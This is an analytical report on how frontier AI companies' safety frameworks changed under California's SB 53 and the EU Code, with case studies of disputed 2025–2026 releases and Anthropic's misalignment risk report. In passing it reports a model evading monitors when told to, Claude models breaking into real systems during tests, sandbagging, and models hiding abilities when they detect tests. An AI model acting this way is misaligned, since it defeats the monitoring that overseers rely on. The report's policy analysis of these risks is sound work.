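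OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself. A model reaches Tier 2 if it does complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It is unclear whether this counts as reliable evasion, and the answer might make little difference because the framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to any tier.

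Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its more specific promises in the document that no law requires, the Preparedness Framework, which attaches safeguards to its thresholds. For example, it calls for protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, and for a halt in development at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. The compliance framework has no equivalent of either rule. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around oversight.

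METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a fuller document could contain. METR based it mainly on the EU Code and marked which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from elsewhere.

| Subject | METR's example | OpenAI's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development | At each doubling of effective computing power, after each later training phase, and before new teams or tools get access | Lighter tests "from time to time" at appropriate points |
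| A cyber threshold | The model solves half of the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Safeguards for that threshold | Protection from most thieves before development, and identity checks for users before release | Measures suited to the model's ability and how people will use it |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because METR's document is an example with placeholders and no company has to operate under it. METR also notes that the Code does not prescribe these particular tiers and safeguards, and that it does not believe its example reduces risk to acceptable levels. But the table shows that a company could comply with the same rules and still make promises that outsiders could check. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, when it planned to test models whenever their effective computing power had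 more than doubled.

For EU purposes, the public document is only a summary, so the AI Office may have the missing tiers for manipulation, limit on risk and testing schedule in the full version. In California, SB 53 enforces only the public document, so the Attorney General cannot penalise OpenAI under its framework for failing to apply a safeguard that the document leaves out.

#### The six questions and a verdict

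| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 | Compliance framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must OpenAI show? | The model's risk with safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, if the model reaches High | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| What if tests are inconclusive? | No general rule | The advisory group may find the model below the threshold or ask for more tests | OpenAI weighs all the evidence, and has sometimes treated the threshold as reached |
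| Must it write down its reasons? | Yes, in ratings and monthly reports | Yes, including a Safeguards Report for models above High | Yes, including when the justification would fail |
| Before which step? | Deployment, and further development at critical risk | Deployment, and further development at Critical | Deployment, and internal use in some cases |
| Who judges? | The chief executive, subject to the board | The chief executive, subject to the board | The same process, with oversight by the Irish subsidiary's board for the EU |
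| What if it fails? | No outside penalty | No outside penalty at the time | Possible penalties in California, and possible action under the EU AI Act |

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite made substantive changes. It improved the framework by adding a proper way to judge safeguards and lowering the threshold for cyberattacks, but weakened it by dropping persuasion, promising fewer audits and making it harder for autonomous models to be rated Critical. The 2026 compliance framework mostly relabels the existing thresholds. The justification is a separate improvement because outsiders may be able to enforce it, but it doesn't set a new standard that would stop a release that would otherwise go ahead.

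OpenAI may change the Preparedness Framework again. In 2025 it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it found that it could not rule out that level for Astra, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work. OpenAI also wrote in this blog post that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a training run, as one sentence of the 2023 framework did. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence is enough, and a company can abandon a standard in a blog post more easily than one in its framework.

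### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind mainly changed which dangers its framework covers. It published the first version days before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and had reached version 3.0 by September 2025. According to METR, version 3.0 covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation and misalignment. The Future of Life Institute lists manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as additions.

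These additions are substantive. A model whose only dangerous ability is manipulation can now cross a threshold. Covering internal deployment matters even more for a model that might be misaligned, because staff could be using it for months before the EU Code requires a full assessment.

Wider coverage doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to do so. Suppose an attack requires four abilities, and tests show that a model has three but are unclear about the fourth. Under a rule-in reading, the model is below the level because nobody has shown that it has all four. Under a rule-out reading, it counts as having reached the level until Google shows that it lacks the fourth.

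This kind of definition helps a developer that accepts the burden of proof, because the developer only has to show that the model lacks one necessary ability. But the argument fails if the list is wrong. An attacker might find a route that needs only three of the abilities, or get the fourth from another tool.

Google's first CBRN level is closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's thresholds are. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds "expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. Expected harm usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model added a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the added expected harm would be one death a year. It is unclear whether that model would reach the level, because "severe" could describe either the attack or the expected harm,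 and one expected death a year might not count as severe.

The Institute found it unclear which body inside Google can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and recommended an executive risk officer and independent audits. It also called on Google to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. Overall, Google's changes substantively widened the range of dangers covered but weakened what the company promises to do if its safeguards are not good enough.

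### Meta

In its first framework, as quoted by METR, Meta promised to stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated". Meta would have to find both that the model had reached the threshold and that safeguards could not reduce the risk enough. If it was unsure about either, it could continue development. On the more natural reading of the Seoul commitments, a developer likewise has to stop only if it finds that the risk is too high.

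Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. In one of these, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory work with biological agents. Larch, which failed every trial, would not meet this threshold. A model that succeeded might not meet it either if a rival's model already gave the same help, because Meta's model would not be the only one that made the attack possible.

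The three companies' baselines can lead to different results for the same model.

| Company | The threshold compares the model with | Effect of a rival's equally dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | None on the threshold, though the marginal-risk clause may allow weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, for CBRN weapons | A world without generative AI | None on the threshold |
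| Meta | Other ways of carrying out the attack, on the natural reading of "uniquely" | May keep Meta's model below the threshold |

If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a competitor, it has to announce this and show that they are still better than the competitor's. Under Meta's wording, a competitor's model could affect whether Meta's model counts as dangerous, so Meta might have nothing to announce. Meta could reply that holding back a model that gives attackers nothing new protects nobody. This argument is most convincing when the competitor's model is already free to download, and much less so when the competitor could still withdraw it or improve its safeguards.

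Meta has since added to its framework. METR's table from December 2025 lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as the only dangers the framework covered. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with adding provisions on loss of control and describing in more detail how it identifies risks. The Institute still counted Meta among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause, and recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework.

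Meta's framework now covers models that might escape human control, which it did not before. This is a substantive expansion, but Meta's pledge to pause is now weaker, so the framework is less likely to hold such a model back. Meta also faces less outside pressure to close this gap than the other three companies, because it has not signed the EU Code.

### xAI

xAI's framework has something that critics often ask other companies for: numbers. METR names it, along with the framework of the start-up Magic, as one of two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A numerical threshold lets an outsider check a test result against it, which is impossible with a phrase such as "meaningful help".

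But a numerical threshold has no effect unless a decision depends on it. xAI's framework begins by describing thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage and improve safety, which leaves it free not to use them. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connected a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". If xAI had a limit of 5% on some dangerous task and a model scored 20%, people outside the company could see that the model had exceeded the limit, but couldn't say what would follow.

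METR, however, counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. The two findings can both be right, because METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, while the Institute asked whether breaching a threshold would have any consequence. A statement that xAI might restrict a model in some circumstances could meet METR's criterion without committing the company to act when a model crosses a particular threshold. The Institute also used evidence up to six months newer than METR's.

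METR found no commitments in xAI's framework to halt development, draw out a model's full abilities during tests, or test at particular times. Without a commitment to thorough testing, the framework's numerical limits are less useful, because a dangerous model can stay below them if testers make little effort.

On this evidence, xAI's thresholds are relabelling, because they describe danger more precisely without changing what the company must do about it. Because xAI signed the EU Code's safety chapter, it must have a stricter decision rule for the EU, and the AI Office may have a fuller framework than the public does. xAI is therefore the company whose public document gives the least idea of what it has agreed to.

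### Checking the verdicts against other assessments

METR checked each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting, and rules for updating the document. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of seven experts to grade companies from A to F. It then averaged the grades from the panel members assigned to each subject. Its grade for safety frameworks covers how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk.

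| Company | METR's elements, December 2025 | Institute's framework grade, summer 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 of 9 | C+ | Stricter and looser rules in 2025, then mostly relabelling and a written justification |
| Google DeepMind | 9 of 9 | C | More dangers covered, but a retreat on pausing |
| Meta | 9 of 9 | C- | More dangers covered, but a retreat on pausing |
| xAI | 6 of 9 | D | Relabelling |

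Both assessments rank the companies in the same order, except that METR's count cannot distinguish between the first three. It also doesn't reflect most of the changes described here. OpenAI's framework contained conditions for halting deployment both before and after it added the exception for careless competitors, so the exception would not have changed its score. Counting elements helps identify frameworks with obvious gaps, such as xAI's, but a strict rule and a weak one count equally.

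The Institute's grades reflect the quality of the frameworks and support the view that none of the four companies has a strong one. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, even though a few months earlier it had dropped its commitment to pause. The Institute criticised that decision, but its experts could decide how much each part of a framework should count. A company can therefore gain credit for covering more dangers and lose credit for promising less, and the single grade doesn't show how much it gained and lost.

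The grades are also a poor guide to what the rules changed. OpenAI published its compliance framework only six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence, so the experts had little time to see how the company would use it. The Institute gave them a summary of the relevant parts of the EU Code and state laws as background, but told them to use their own judgement and did not ask them to grade compliance. It relied mainly on public information, which it acknowledged makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. This is a particular problem for OpenAI and xAI, whose full EU frameworks may contain more than their public documents.

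Readers also cannot measure progress by comparing these grades with the percentages that Stelling and colleagues gave in 2025, because the Institute used four broad indicators instead of their 65 criteria. Both ranked Anthropic first, which suggests that they agree on what makes a framework better, but a C+ could be better or worse than the 2025 median of 18%.

The trend in the Institute's own grades is a little more useful because the Institute kept most of its indicators the same. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind's stayed at C, Meta's rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. But these grades cover six subjects, including whistleblowing and current harms, and the Institute added two indicators, one on military use. xAI's fall could therefore have little to do with its framework.

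The Institute's written findings are clearer than its grades. It observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides. OpenAI's compliance framework fits this description. It is longer and more specific about process than California law requires, but it leaves open how much risk OpenAI will accept.

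## What happened when models were released

Three releases in 2025 and 2026 led to public disputes over whether a developer had followed its own framework. The companies and their critics mostly agreed on how the models had scored but disagreed about what the rules covered, and each company decided that for itself. In other cases, developers added safeguards or delayed their work even though nobody had shown that a model was dangerous, and their frameworks didn't always require this.

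Gallagher describes all three disputes. She writes for The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, so her account is a critic's, but much of her evidence is what the companies published or told her group.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted the burden of proof on cyber ability, writing in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold but was treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

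The dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI then had to apply. Its Preparedness Framework calls for protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". But according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

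In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. It added that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

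OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape control. But OpenAI was cautious about only one of the two abilities it was uncertain about. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it treated the model as lacking autonomy without being able to test for that robustly, so the safeguards didn't apply.

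The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. OpenAI said it had complied. The company had not yet published its separate compliance framework, so the Preparedness Framework was probably the document California could have enforced.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, nearly double the 45.1% Google had reported for the first version a few months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

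Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run extra safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

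The timing supports this inference but doesn't prove it. A higher puzzle score doesn't show that a model has become better at biology or hacking. But Google's promise depends on whether performance has increased, not on whether the increase is dangerous, and this increase is hard to call immaterial. If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't check because Google gave them only the conclusion.

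### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's case is the simplest because its rule included a number. In its framework of August 2025, xAI set a limit for deployment of 50% dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A test of honesty in conversation may indeed reveal little about how well a model writes software. But Gallagher points out that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. An agent that misreports what it has done to a company's code could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about its opinions. If xAI thought the test was wrong for coding models, it could have written an exception and a substitute test into its framework a week earlier.

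xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it fits her description of a score just under the limit only as a dishonesty rate.) Here the evidence really was inconclusive. If the test had 1,000 questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 51.6%:

0.49 + 1.645 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.516

If xAI had been required to rule out a true score above the limit at that confidence level, it would have had to improve the model or test it further. Instead, xAI compared the observed score with the limit and released the model.

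### Safeguards against dangers nobody had shown

Anthropic and OpenAI have each added safeguards to a model because they could not show that it was safe without them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard the same day because it thought it could still rule this out for that model. Anthropic's framework at the time required both decisions.

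Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated its capability in biology and chemistry as High and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI's advisory group to decide that such a model fell below the High threshold, so OpenAI was more cautious than the framework required.

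Caution was relatively easy in both cases because the safeguards were ready, so neither company had to choose between breaking a rule and holding back a product. OpenAI would have found it much harder to be as cautious about misalignment with GPT-5.3-Codex, since nobody has equally well-tested safeguards against misalignment.

Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the models through these platforms. An internal setting had switched off blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the flagged conversations. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

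Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate testing of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. If Sonnet 5 caught the cases that mattered, this suggests that few people, if any, got serious help with a weapon. Anthropic had made the cautious decision about Claude Opus 4, but for eleven months it did not know that the protections that decision relied on did not cover some users.

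In August 2026, OpenAI went further and paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. In the week of 17 August, it also delayed a model release for a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter *AI #181* noted that Astra was still on track for a wide release despite the pause, and OpenAI has since released it.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

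Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August contains the fullest public argument about misalignment in these cases. It covers the company's models up to 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. The argument's eight main claims resemble the types of safety case that Clymer and colleagues described, in which a developer argues that the model can't do the harm, wouldn't do it, or would be stopped.

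| Claim | Anthropic's argument | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low | Trustworthiness |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
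| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is low | Trustworthiness |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Control |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Control |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which misalignment could cause harm | Completeness |
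| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Separate threat |

Anthropic gives four grounds for claim 3. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and its alignment assessment found it unlikely in these models. Its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and the way it trained these models both suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four alone supports "very unlikely", so claim 3 depends on combining them.

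For claim 5, Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of models separately. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does worse work than it could across many tasks. It thinks a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use than from internal use, where models can have access to the systems that build their successors.

In August, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", its rating in February. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" the previous autumn. Anthropic also changed the order of its argument. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) began with what one would expect from earlier models and training methods, then gave the results of alignment tests.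 The August argument began with what the models could not do.

#### How much risk is "low"?

The main claims express likelihood in words, which readers could translate into very different numbers. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for one route to catastrophe, in which Anthropic has missed severe, general misalignment, the model can act unnoticed, and the safeguards fail.

| Step | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
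|---|---|---|
| The model has this misalignment ("very unlikely") | 2% | 10% |
| It has strong covert capabilities ("unlikely") | 10% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail (they are "somewhat likely" to work) | 30% | 45% |
| All three together | 0.06% | 1.35% |

The unfavourable result is more than twenty times the favourable one. The favourable result is well below the 0.25% that Greenblatt would tolerate for an existential risk, while the unfavourable result exceeds even the 1% limit used earlier for Larch.

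Multiplying the steps also assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. A model that can act unnoticed is more likely to get past both an alignment test and monitoring. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. If so, claims 1 and 3 could fail together, because a model that detects a test can hide both its abilities and its aims.

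Other parts of the report give more reason for doubt. The table of contents of the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In one, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, which bears on whether safeguards would catch a misaligned model. In another, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, which might have produced such a model.

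An incident that Anthropic found after the report's cut-off date raises a similar problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the break-ins are weaker evidence of bad intentions. One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, shortly before the model's release. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic therefore did not know about the break-in when it rated the misalignment risk very low in February.

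### METR agreed with the conclusion but not the proof

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

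The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give outside evaluators much more access.

Whether Anthropic's case succeeds depends on what a rule would have required. METR's answer would probably be enough for release if the developer had to show that the overall risk was low, but the same report would fail if the developer had to rule out dangerous misalignment. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires a detailed justification. Anthropic's argument is detailed, with its weaknesses listed, but the Code doesn't specify which of these standards a justification has to meet.

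Claim 1 convinced METR, but it is also the part of the argument most likely to stop working, because it gets weaker as models become more capable. The case for release then has to depend more on alignment tests and safeguards, where METR found the evidence poor. Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to make this shift, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic was not yet ready for it.

METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence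 alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, which would have come too late under a rule that required proof before release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review and almost four months after the date the Risk Report covered, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. METR may have been wrong about July, but a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed a threshold will tend to announce the crossing late.

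#### Evidence that readers cannot check

In a related study, METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger the study was meant to measure. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where experts might disagree.

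In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks access alone would not be enough. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. On this view, an auditor with full access to Anthropic would still have no agreed way to decide whether "very unlikely" was right.

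### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model. Reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This will presumably delay the model's release too, but delaying training is a different decision from refusing to sell a finished model.

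Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard than the company had reached. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

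This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, because nobody had to show that the next model would be dangerous. None of the three instruments clearly does this at such an early stage. But Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment have become good enough. Without a published criterion for ending the delay, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has met its higher standard in January or has only waited as long as it could.

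Nothing in the Responsible Scaling Policy clearly required the delay. Crossing the threshold for automated research doesn't require a pause, and the policy's remaining commitments to wait depend mostly on what competitors do. So Anthropic paused voluntarily, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. Karnofsky had defended dropping the promise partly by arguing that one company stopping alone did little good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The delay fits his narrower view that companies should slow down enough to make progress safely.

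Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that waits. A six-week delay is also far easier to accept than the multi-year pause Karnofsky feared under the old policy.

Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. A waiting period gives testers time, but unless the developer also has to show something by the end of it, work can resume even if the evidence is no clearer.

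### What regulators have done

By early December 2026, neither California's Attorney General nor the EU AI Office had announced a finding on any of the three disputed releases. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI for public nuisance over an agent that hacked another company. The suit could lead to changes in how OpenAI works, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the misalignment safeguards. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments, but it had not announced a decision.

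Timing explains part of this. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 four months before SB 53 took effect and almost a year before the Commission could impose fines. When OpenAI and Google released their models in February 2026, the Commission still could not impose fines, but SB 53 was in force. California had some public evidence for a case against OpenAI, whose own report raised doubts about whether it had followed its framework. But to win, the state would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread an ambiguous clause in its own framework, and the penalty would have been small.

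Some scrutiny may have taken place in private. Google has signed the EU Code, so it must update a model's Model Report before offering a deliberately changed version. The AI Office could check whether Google updated its report before 12 February and which model Deep Think was running on. It could also ask for OpenAI's justification and safety margins for GPT-5.3-Codex. The public doesn't know whether xAI's coding model met the Act's conditions for systemic risk. If it did, the Office should have a report on that model too.

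Companies also send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could include models such as Anthropic's Model 2. An official who read a summary might learn of a danger months before the public did, but could not order the company to stop using the model.

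## Did the rules cause the changes?

SB 53 and the EU Code led companies to write new documents, and the Code probably led OpenAI to promise a written justification. There is much less evidence that either changed a decision about release. Competition and the difficulty of confirming or ruling out models' dangers explain why Anthropic removed its pause better than the rules do.

### Four kinds of evidence

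The final texts of the Code and SB 53 can't have caused Anthropic to adopt its rule-out wording. Anthropic introduced that wording on 15 October 2024, according to its policy's changelog, nine months before the Commission published the Code and almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53. But companies also respond to drafts and failed bills, and the first version of SB 1047, which would have required developers to exclude a hazardous capability, had been public since early 2024.

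Timing alone doesn't show what caused a policy change. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it since February 2025, before Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 to require frameworks. The week version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was also threatening Anthropic with penalties unless it lifted its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic said the revision and the threats were unrelated.

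Copied phrases are better evidence of where a text came from. OpenAI's compliance framework uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and the Code's phrase "foreseeable conditions" for when a justification would fail. OpenAI is unlikely to have arrived at both independently. But a shared phrase proves at most that the company's drafters had read the law, and sometimes the law's wording came from the companies. If a term appears in a company's framework in 2023 and in a statute in 2025, the company is the more likely source.

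The reasons a company gives are the most direct evidence of what its leaders were thinking, but the company chooses which reasons to publish. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it cited ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It didn't mention legal risk, but few companies would admit to dropping a promise for that reason. A reason deserves more weight if it embarrasses the company, like Karnofsky's admission that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic to find its models harmless.

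The best evidence would come from comparing two similar developers, only one of which had to follow a rule. The closest comparison is between Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which signed it. All four weakened their pledges to pause, so signing the Code did not prevent this change and does not seem to have been necessary for it. But Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and four companies are a very small sample.

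A rule can also affect models in places where it doesn't apply. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for separate markets, because each one costs so much. If so, the Code could make a model safer in California as well as in Europe, and someone comparing the two places would wrongly conclude that the Code had done nothing.

Comparing two documents from the same company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover many of the same models, but the framework, which is the one California can enforce, commits the company to less. Anthropic chose which promises went into each document, so the difference shows which promises it was willing to make enforceable, but not what it would have promised without the law.

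### Did the rules push companies toward justification?

CSET makes the strongest case that the rules would change what companies do. It wrote in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Assessments at the time had found that companies almost never defined how much risk they would accept. The Code requires signatories to set that limit in advance and to justify each release against it.

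Writing a justification can plausibly change decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed its ASL-3 protections met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that it helped the company see where its safeguards were weakest. When staff later proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. If the duty to update a Model Report has the same effect, the Code may be influencing many small decisions that are never made public.

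But Anthropic wrote that report under its voluntary policy, two months before the Commission published the Code, and CSET was only predicting the Code's effects. The best evidence since then is OpenAI's promise to write a justification that includes the conditions under which its argument would fail.

No company has publicly said that it held a model back because it could not write the justification the Code requires. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and not to the public. A company might also add a safeguard during its assessment and never mention that the first version of the model failed.

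### Did they produce documents and leave decisions alone?

Gallagher thinks so. In her view, an auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework would probably find that it did, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. OpenAI's compliance framework also partly fits this account, since most of its capability tiers come from its voluntary framework.

The release decisions are also consistent with this. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Agent, before SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for these models applied. OpenAI cited its voluntary framework when it paused some work on Astra in August 2026. The disputed releases of February 2026 went ahead even though SB 53 was in force.

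There are two reasons for caution. The Midas Project's dashboard tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, so it will contain more broken promises than kept ones. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so companies' decisions before then are weak evidence of how they behave under the Code when they can be fined.

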